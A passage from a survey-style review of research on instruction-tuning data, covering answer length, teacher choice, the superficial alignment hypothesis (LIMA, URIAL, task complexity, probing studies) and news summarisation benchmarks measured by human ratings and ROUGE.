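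In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept only Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers, regardless of accuracy. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B tuned on these answers beat the same model tuned on all of Alpaca or on the 1,000 answers with the highest ratings. It also won 46% of comparisons and lost 28% against a model tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers picked and edited by hand.

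Most of the 1,000 longest answers were rated only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them. The two selection rules chose largely different records, yet judges preferred both resulting models to the original. These preferences therefore don't show that AlpaGasus succeeded because its training answers were accurate.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether judges preferred the model tuned on long answers only because its replies were longer. In one test, they stopped the rival models from ending a reply before 150 tokens, but this control is weak because a model forced past its natural ending may just ramble. In a fairer test, they used prompts to bring the replies of two Mistral models to 184 and 197 tokens, and the judges still preferred the model tuned on long answers. People told to ignore length chose that model over the one tuned on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. LIMA's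 training answers are twice as long as the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, yet they did not produce a better model.

The student model seems to learn something besides length from long answers, perhaps how to develop a reply and stay on the subject. But choosing long answers also means choosing requests that call for them, and it gives the student more text to learn from in each record. Zhao and colleagues say it remains unclear which parts of a dataset matter.

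The gains were also small in absolute terms. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. It reached 6.0% after GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the 1,000 answers with better structure and detail, although the model's replies became slightly shorter. On four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, the model tuned on the rewritten answers averaged 56.4, and the untuned model averaged 53.1. Zhao and colleagues argue that both models have the same factual knowledge from pretraining and that tuning helped the model use it. Part of the gain may come from the truthfulness test, on which eleven of the twelve datasets in the Camels study also raised LLaMA 13B's score.

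### Stronger and weaker teachers

Developers usually take training answers from the strongest model they can get. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then tuned five small base models on each set of answers. They later tuned a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on some of the sets. Each score below is the mean of the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the win rate on Arena-Hard.

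| Teacher | Teacher's size | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 12.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 7.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 10.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 15.0 | 30.3 |

Gemma 2 9B was a much better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B, which is 45 times its size. The effect of size is less clear within a model family. Xu and colleagues stress the cases in which a larger model was a worse teacher than a smaller one from the same family, but the largest Qwen2.5 model was the best teacher for both students in the table, and some of the differences in the cases they stress are small. Xu and colleagues also repeated one run with different samples of the instructions, and the score varied by about a point.

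In a separate comparison with a different set of instructions, GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers. Its student scored 5.7, while Gemma 2 9B's student scored 14.9. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's short answers lowered its student's score with the judges. This is a serious limitation because model judges produced every score in the study. The results show which teachers' style earns high scores from GPT judges, but may be weak evidence of which teachers make a student correct more often.

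The ranking of teachers also depends on the rest of the experiment. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same student as in the last column above, on answers to about 450,000 requests that people had typed into chatbots. The student scored higher on MT-Bench when Llama 3.1 405B wrote the answers (6.82) than when Gemma 2 27B did (6.40). The two studies used different instructions and different tests, and either difference could explain why the order reversed.

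Ma and colleagues also tested the effects of the answers and the instructions separately. The chatbot users' original answers came from 25 models from 2023. Tuning on the best of those answers gave a score of 4.15, which was 2.7 points lower than tuning on answers from a newer model. The researchers also compared human-written instructions with model-written ones, using the same teacher and 49,052 records of each. Tuning on the human-written instructions gave a score of 6.20, compared with 5.61 for the model-written ones. This comparison slightly favours the human-written instructions, because the researchers kept only the best-rated ninth of their human-written set.

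They repeated the procedure in Japanese. The student models became good at role-play, creative writing and science questions but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture, which suggests that the models learned from the data to answer in Japanese but gained little knowledge.

### Human and model answers to the same questions

Unlike the comparisons above, *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compares human and model answers to the same questions. It uses existing benchmarks of mathematics, programming and common sense that come with human-written solutions. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same training questions, up to 1,000 per benchmark, and the researchers tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on each set of answers. A program then scored the tuned models' final answers for correctness.

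| Student and benchmark | Before this training | Human solutions | GPT-4's | Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Mistral, MATH algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Mistral, common sense | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 2, MATH algebra | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2, common sense | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |

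Students trained on GPT-4's answers scored higher than those trained on human answers in all ten pairings of student and benchmark, and students trained on Claude's answers did so in nine, although some margins were tiny. This is good evidence that a stronger model's answers can improve capability, since no judge was involved. The human solutions are the benchmarks' own reference solutions, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the difference.

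The gap was even wider on a different benchmark. Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 41.3 to 26.4 after it trained on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3 when it trained on GPT-4's instead.

Model-written answers may be better training data because they include more of the working. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human algebra solutions into detailed steps. The expanded solutions were longer than GPT-4's own answers (484 tokens against 329), but Mistral scored only 22.3 after training on them. Ren and colleagues concluded that the trained models learned better from text that was already familiar to them.

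Both students were chat models, which their developers had already trained to answer like an assistant. Training on terse textbook solutions may have undone some of that, so the same experiment on base models could give a smaller difference.

*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a related result from converting a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read bytes instead of tokens. When the training loss included earlier parts of conversations that others had written, the converted model became 26% worse at predicting code and 16% worse at predicting English. The damage disappeared when the loss covered only the original model's own latest reply. The conversion was meant to preserve the model's abilities, so the result doesn't show which data is best for adding new ones.

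### The fit between data and student

Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. In Ren and colleagues' data, every model's answers had lower perplexity for the student models than the human solutions did.

Xu and colleagues built a similar idea into a formula for choosing a teacher before any training. If $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers and $L$ is their average loss under the student's base model, their compatibility-adjusted reward is

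$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L},$$

with $\beta$ set to 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teacher's answers have a reward of 20 and a loss of 1.0, while another's have a reward of 18 and a loss of 0.7. The first teacher gets $20/4 = 5.0$ and the second $18/3.1 \approx 5.8$, so the formula picks the second, whose answers are slightly worse but easier to learn.

The formula ranked teachers well; its average rank correlation with the students' actual results was 0.89. But the reward alone reached 0.87, and when Xu and colleagues used a smaller reward model, the average was 0.80 with or without the adjustment. The Gemma 2 2B base model learned more from its own instruction-tuned version than from any other teacher, including every larger one, which is better evidence that fit matters.

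The broadest evidence comes from Harada and colleagues, who tuned ten base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and found that low perplexity was linked to larger gains. However, low perplexity is not a sign of good content. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), deliberately repetitive answers written by a model had lower perplexity than GPT-4's normal ones.

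Harada and colleagues found that Alpaca and UltraChat, both written by OpenAI models, helped fairly consistently, while the academic Flan data harmed most skills. Using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 gave no consistent advantage. They did not report how much of the variation in scores was due to the dataset and how much to the base model.

They also mapped 757 tuned models by the probabilities that each gives to the text of 1,950 test questions. The models grouped clearly by base model but only weakly by dataset. This shows how little tuning changes a model overall, as one would expect after a few thousand examples. But the map compares probabilities rather than correct answers, so we can't use it to work out how much of a benchmark score comes from the data.

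### What changes along with the data

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, as the comparison of Alpaca with Vicuna did. Filtering Alpaca by accuracy or length keeps the teacher but changes the mix of prompts. Xu and colleagues kept the prompts and changed the teacher, as in GPT4-Alpaca, but answers from a new teacher also differ in length, layout and error rate. Ren and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the answers, but their control for detail still let the wording vary. A cleaner experiment would take human and model answers to the same prompts, keep only the correct ones, match them for length and use them to tune models that have had no earlier chat training.

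The training method also matters. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on seven small datasets and averaged its scores on 18 standard tasks. The untuned model scored 49.3. After ordinary tuning, the averages ranged from 45.3 to 48.8, so every dataset appeared to do slight harm. Computing the loss on the instruction as well as the answer raised all seven averages by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and the model tuned on LIMA's data scored 49.6, just above the untuned model. The largest gain required no change to the training examples, yet it equals most of the 3.5-point gap between the best and worst datasets under ordinary tuning.

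## Experiments with very little tuning data, or none

If a base model becomes a good assistant after almost no tuning data, that data can't have supplied most of the skill. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried tuning models on only 1,000 examples, then putting just three examples in a prompt, and then tuning on answers without their instructions.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for tuning, because the model mainly has to learn which of the many formats it has seen to use for a helpful reply.

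Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples with answers written by people rather than by a teacher model. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but a uniform style of answer, so from Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of a certain length and dropped any in the first person.

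"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned LLaMA 65B, the largest LLaMA model, on these examples to produce LIMA, and tuned a second copy on Alpaca's 52,000. Crowd workers compared the two models' answers to 300 prompts and tended to prefer LIMA's. They also rated LIMA equal to or better than text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's data, in 65% of cases, and equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43%.

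Alpaca has 52 times as many examples as LIMA but only about six times as many tokens (4.4 million against roughly 750,000), because LIMA's examples are much longer. The test somewhat favoured LIMA. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge having been in contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts. Careful curation may not explain the result, since a model tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers later beat one tuned on LIMA's data.

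Zhou and colleagues also tuned LLaMA 7B on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, and its scores stayed flat. Removing the quality and style filters lowered the score by half a point on a six-point scale. But these scores were ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness, which may level off before capability does, as Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench scores did.

The clearest sign that LIMA's base model already had some of the skills comes from longer conversations. LIMA's training examples each contained a single exchange at first, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 multi-turn conversations to the data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model much about keeping track of a discussion. However, the test covered only ten chats, and the researchers graded them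 themselves.

### A prompt instead of tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt but not the base model's parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts the same text of about 1,000 tokens before every request. The text describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant and gives three example questions with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style by restating the question, working through numbered points and ending with a summary. One example asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer is a refusal followed by other advice.

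The test of URIAL used 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Factuality | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, bare template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plainly written examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.33 |
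| Vicuna-7B (tuned) | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.46 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat (tuned) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.81 | 4.83 | 4.75 |

The version of Vicuna in the table is an imitation model built on Llama-2-7B. URIAL gave the same base model 85% of Vicuna's gain in helpfulness and 86% of its gain in factuality. URIAL's three examples can't contain all the facts needed to answer 800 requests, so the base model must already have contained many of them, or GPT-4 rated well-presented answers as more factual. Both are probably true, because presentation had a large effect on the scores. With plainly written examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 on average, though its answers were also less than half as long as with URIAL.

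With the two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the developers' own tuned versions. Tuning may have removed some of Mistral's knowledge, though the evidence here is a single example. With URIAL, the base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, whereas Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not. The open models remained weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents.

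### How often base and tuned models choose the same token

Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models token by token. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

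Most of the tokens outside the base model's top three concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In one answer about dog breeds, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's weight and length first. Disagreements between the base and tuned models were most common at the start of an answer and became rarer as it went on. Lin and colleagues found a similarly small share of changed tokens for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

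These figures overstate how similar the two models are in use. The base model always continued from text that the chat model had written, including the opening that set the direction of the answer. On its own, it could take a different direction from the first token. A few tokens can also make an answer wrong, for example by changing the result of a calculation. At the rate Lin and colleagues measured, about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer fall outside the base model's top three.

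Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. The researchers therefore tested directly how simple the change from a base model to an assistant is.

### Training on answers without instructions

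Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's data, including the added conversations, but replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the model was trained on good answers without the instructions they belonged to. They used AlpacaEval with length control to compare this model with a copy tuned on the full data.

| What they did to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
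|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Trained it on LIMA's answers only | 43.3% |
| Trained it on school maths problems | 23.7% |
| Trained it on poems | 22.9% |
| Trained it on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Trained it on recipes | 14.6% |
| Trained it on chess games | 2.1% |
| Added three handwritten rules, with no training | 24.4% |

Two equally good models would each win 50% of comparisons, so leaving out the instructions made the model only slightly worse. Some answers begin by restating the question, which might have revealed the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues removed these openings when tuning a second base model, OLMo-7B, and its win rate hardly changed.

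The base model apparently already connects instructions with suitable answers. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of records from Alpaca's data and tested whether

$$P(\text{its own answer} \mid \text{instruction}) > P(\text{another record's answer} \mid \text{instruction}).$$

The untuned Llama-2-7B gave the more suitable of two answers a higher probability in 80.4% of pairs, and the tuned model did so in 77.4%. An untuned model can rank the answers correctly and still be a poor assistant, because it may give both a much lower probability than some other continuation, such as another request. Training on answers alone raises the probability of answers in general, and the model then produces a suitable one because it already ranked suitable answers higher.

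Even models trained on a single kind of task could answer other kinds of requests. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems gave an ordinary explanation in prose. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered nearly everything with a list of moves.

The handwritten rules changed the probabilities without changing the model's parameters. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, the new probability is

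$$P_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the end of the answer steadily more likely, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third raises or lowers 15 fixed tokens wherever they occur. All three were necessary, as dropping any one of them cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no knowledge of any subject, so whatever was useful in the answers came from the base model.

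A model with a 24% win rate still loses about three comparisons in four, and the rule-based answers that Hewitt and colleagues print are coherent but not always helpful. The base models may also have seen instruction data in pretraining, as Qwen2.5 may have. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo because its developers had not deliberately included any. It gave similar results, with a win rate of 43.7% after training on answers alone.

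### Skills that keep growing with more data

LIMA, URIAL and the experiments without instructions all relied on preference judgments about open-ended answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with checkable answers instead. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Performance kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as

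$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 4, for example, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by $2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$ and take a model from 40% to about 48%. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it had not done so within the amounts they tried.

They also tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task.

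| Test | Accuracy after LIMA's data | Accuracy after task data | GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred the task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Several-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that gave fewer than a third as many correct answers as the other model. A preference test would therefore have picked the wrong model as better at mathematics, and some of the earlier evidence for the hypothesis may be misleading for the same reason.

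To see what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes on GSM8K correlated slightly more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93), but this adds little evidence because the difference is small and both kinds of error fell as the data grew.

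The evidence that tuning improves models' mathematics is strong, and the trend also held on GSM1k, a newer test that the models are unlikely to have seen. It is less certain whether tuning created the skill or taught the models to apply a method they already had more consistently. The base model also mattered a great deal, since better base models stayed ahead at every amount of data and larger ones gained more from additional examples.

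Raghavendra and colleagues also tested new knowledge, using 100 news events that occurred after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question and one that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. They compared the base model with a copy tuned on older multi-step questions.

| What the model saw about the events | Base model: direct / further step | Tuned model: direct / further step |
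|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 / 12 | 32 / 27 |
| The events, in further training | 65 / 37 | 81 / 55 |
| The relevant event, in the prompt | 49 / 34 | 86 / 71 |

The tuned model made much better use of the new facts. But it was already ahead before it had seen any of them, and it can't have learned about later events from the older questions. Its lead in the first row probably comes from better guessing and more direct answers, which may also explain part of its lead in the other rows.

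*What makes Reasoning Models Different? (2025)* accepts that much of the difference between base models and ordinary chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that the difference may be less superficial for models trained to reason at length.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

The two sides were partly arguing about words. "Knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" had no agreed definitions, so one side could point to how few examples a model needs and the other to how much it gains from more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. If $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score and $\theta$ the parameters of a model that the program may use, then

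$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ with } \theta \text{ on } T \ge \delta\}.$$

$C(T_\delta)$ is the same quantity for programs with no access to a model. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many tasks, $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small when $\theta$ is a pretrained model.

A program that answers 90% of school maths problems correctly without a language model would have to include everything needed to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call a base model may only need to specify how the model should answer. If the first program were a billion bits long and the second 10,000 (both invented figures), the base model would hold nearly all the information that the task requires.

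No method can compute the length of the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built short programs and measured them, which gives an upper limit. They used three methods, each based on an earlier argument for the hypothesis:

- The program contains a prompt, as in URIAL.
- The program contains some training examples and tunes the model on them before answering, as with LIMA or with small sets of reasoning traces.
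- The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained in advance.

The base model compresses the prompts and examples. A token that it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the training loss in different units. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15. The sentence about the spider's legs has a total loss of 2.2, so it would take about 3 bits. Text that the base model already expects therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length.

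Without adaptation, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. By comparison, the first stage of pretraining for the smaller Olmo 3 7B used some 24 terabytes of text.

They then compared the base models with versions that had been through post-training (instruction tuning and any later training, such as reinforcement learning). For the Olmo 3 7B base model, the shortest program they found that reached its best GSM8K score was 5 million bits long. For IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable rules such as "use only lowercase", it was 25 million bits. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the post-trained model's scores. Post-training therefore shortened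 the program by a factor of roughly 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval.

The most extreme case was SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters. It reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all the model's parameters at 16 bits each. A program that long could hold a completely retrained copy of the model, so it is hardly a small adjustment to the base model.

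These results support the hypothesis because a few hundred bytes can turn a base model that fails most school maths problems into one that solves most of them. They also support its critics, since whether it holds depends on the target score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reconcile their results with those of Raghavendra and colleagues by accepting that some tasks may need far more information at high scores. They do not say how small a program must be to count as "superficial".

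Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program they tried got the higher score from the base model. A better program might exist, since the program lengths they report are all upper limits. The post-training data of both models also included material related to GSM8K and IFEval, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Some may also come from the middle of training, because most of the experiments used base models from the end of the first pretraining stage, and SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and post-training.

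The length of a program also doesn't show how hard it was to find. The researchers trained their maths adapters on up to 395,000 examples but counted only the size of the finished adapter. For IFEval, another model, Olmo 3 32B Think, wrote the training answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. A teacher's answers could therefore be very useful for finding the right adjustment even if the adjustment contains little information. A low complexity does rule out that the student has absorbed a large body of its teacher's facts, because those facts would not fit in 151 kilobytes.

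### What post-training changes inside a model

Task complexity measures how much information an adjustment needs, but not what the adjustment does. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined whether post-training changes what a model represents internally or how it turns that information into an answer. The study used six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

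Laubrock measured the internal information with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. One test used statements with a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and another used assorted factual statements. The scores below show how well the probes separated true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, a negative score means that false statements looked truer than true ones, and the maximum is 4.54.

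| Statements | Model | Probe on the base model | Base model's answers | Answers after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation | OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| With a negation | Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Assorted facts | OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Assorted facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

Both base models contained the information needed to judge every negated statement, but they barely used it in their answers or gave the opposite answer. Instruction tuning largely or completely fixed this. It changed much less for the assorted facts, where the models were limited by the information they contained. A test with an answer key would count the improvement on negated statements as a large gain in capability, although the base models already had the information. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, by contrast, judged the negated statements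 perfectly, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse at it after tuning.

To find where tuning had changed the models, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other. In Apertus, a combination of the tuned model's first 12 layers and the base model's remaining 20 judged negated statements about as well as the tuned model, so tuning had changed more than the final steps. In OLMo 2, Laubrock copied the tuned model's internal activity for the words of the statement into the base model. Doing this at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so tuning had also changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement.

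Laubrock concludes that the results on how the models represent text largely fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but that the change is not confined to the last stages of processing. The change is also not always an improvement. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the post-trained models did worse on average than their base models, even though probes could separate the two kinds of text well. OLMo 2's tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a search found none to judge who had written a text.

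To test whether such examples make the difference, Laubrock tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 news texts labelled as human or AI. On new articles from the same sources, the score was −0.30 without the labelled texts and 4.28 with them. It stayed close to zero when the labels were random or when the added task was a yes-or-no question about the article's topic, so practice at giving one-word answers was not enough to raise it. Correct labels also helped with articles from a local newspaper (2.18) and summaries of textbooks (1.39).

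On short chat messages, however, the model trained with correct labels scored −0.58, worse than chance. AI-written news and AI-written chat have different distinguishing features, and the model applied what it had learned from news to both. Still, about 2,000 examples were enough to make OLMo 2 use information it already had. These were all one-word judgments, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning works the same way when a model has to write a long answer or a chain of reasoning.

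## Summarisation: instruction tuning against model size

Laubrock's models only had to give one-word judgments. A summary is longer, but the source text supplies the facts, so a student model can write a good one without all of its teacher's knowledge. Summarisation is therefore one of the tasks where instruction tuning is more likely to make up for a small base model.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate news summaries by ten language models. They took 100 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Each summary went to three crowd workers, who marked whether it was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The models included three sizes of GPT-3 and OpenAI's instruction-tuned versions of them. The table shows their results on CNN/DailyMail, with and without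 five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Faithful, no examples | Coherence, no examples | Faithful, five examples | Coherence, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M, untuned | 29% | 1.92 | 86% | 3.73 |
| GPT-3 6.7B, untuned | 29% | 1.77 | 97% | 3.87 |
| GPT-3 175B, untuned | 76% | 2.65 | 99% | 3.95 |
| Tuned 350M | 88% | 4.02 | 84% | 3.84 |
| Tuned 6.7B | 97% | 4.24 | 96% | 4.30 |
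| Tuned 175B | 99% | 4.15 | 98% | 4.13 |

Without examples, the tuned 350M model scored 4.02 for coherence, while the untuned 175B model, which is 500 times larger, scored 2.65. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, not size, is the key to summarising without examples.

Five short example articles with summaries raised the untuned 175B model's coherence to 3.95, closing 87% of the gap to its tuned version. For the two smaller models, the examples closed 86% and 85% of the gap. Five examples can't teach a model to summarise, so the base models must already have had most of the skill. Without examples, they often didn't follow the instruction. The untuned 175B model once summarised an article about an expensive handbag and then added "What is the main idea of the article?", as if continuing a school worksheet.

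Larger models still wrote more accurate summaries. Without examples in the prompt, 12% of the tuned 350M model's summaries were unfaithful to the article, compared with 1% for the tuned 175B model. The difference was almost the same for the untuned models when they were given five examples (14% and 1%).

On XSum, adding examples reduced the share of the tuned 175B model's summaries that were faithful from 97% to 77%. Each reference summary in XSum is the bold opening of a BBC article, which is removed from the text, so the summary can contain facts that appear nowhere else. Raters found only 37% of these reference summaries faithful. Seeing just five of them apparently led the model to add unsupported details.

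The study doesn't test model-generated data, since OpenAI tuned its models largely on answers and rankings from people. Zhang and colleagues inferred the sizes of the tuned models from the models' names, and couldn't tell which part of the tuning had helped. They suggest three possible causes: the quality of the summaries in the tuning data, the use of human preferences and the variety of tasks.

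### What ROUGE can measure

Human ratings are slow to collect, so most experiments with model-generated data use ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words. If $P$ is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

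Suppose the reference is "The bank raised interest rates on Monday". The summary "The bank cut interest rates on Monday" shares six of its seven words and scores 86 out of 100, although it gets the main fact wrong. "Borrowing costs went up this week" scores zero. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Both are stricter about wording, but they can't detect a false statement either.

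The reference summaries are also a problem. In CNN/DailyMail, they are bullet points from the two news websites, and raters gave them 3.20 for coherence, lower than the tuned 350M model's summaries. Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L ranked models on CNN/DailyMail much as people did for relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.72. On XSum, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so models with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful.

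The researchers then paid freelance writers to summarise some of the same articles. With these summaries as references for XSum, ROUGE-L scores matched the faithfulness ratings much more closely. Raters as a group liked the freelancers' summaries and the tuned 175B model's equally well, but individual raters disagreed almost completely about which were better. The writers paraphrased far more, while the model often copied whole sentences. A rater may therefore score a model higher or lower because of its style rather than its accuracy.

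### Summaries by imitation models

Gudibande and colleagues did test model-generated data. Besides their broad dataset of ChatGPT conversations, they trained models on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 Reddit posts. They then tested the models on CNN/DailyMail articles, with two examples in the prompt. The shares are how much of the gap to ChatGPT each model closed.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Share closed | ROUGE-2 | Share closed | ROUGE-L |
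|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 22.1 | – | 9.7 | – | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, broad imitation | 28.7 | 37% | 11.3 | 22% | 19.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, targeted imitation | 29.2 | 40% | 12.0 | 32% | 19.2 |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 27.3 | – | 11.6 | – | 19.3 |
| LLaMA-13B, broad imitation | 30.7 | 27% | 11.9 | 5% | 20.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, targeted imitation | 33.6 | 50% | 13.4 | 33% | 21.6 |
| ChatGPT | 39.9 | – | 17.0 | – | 25.9 |

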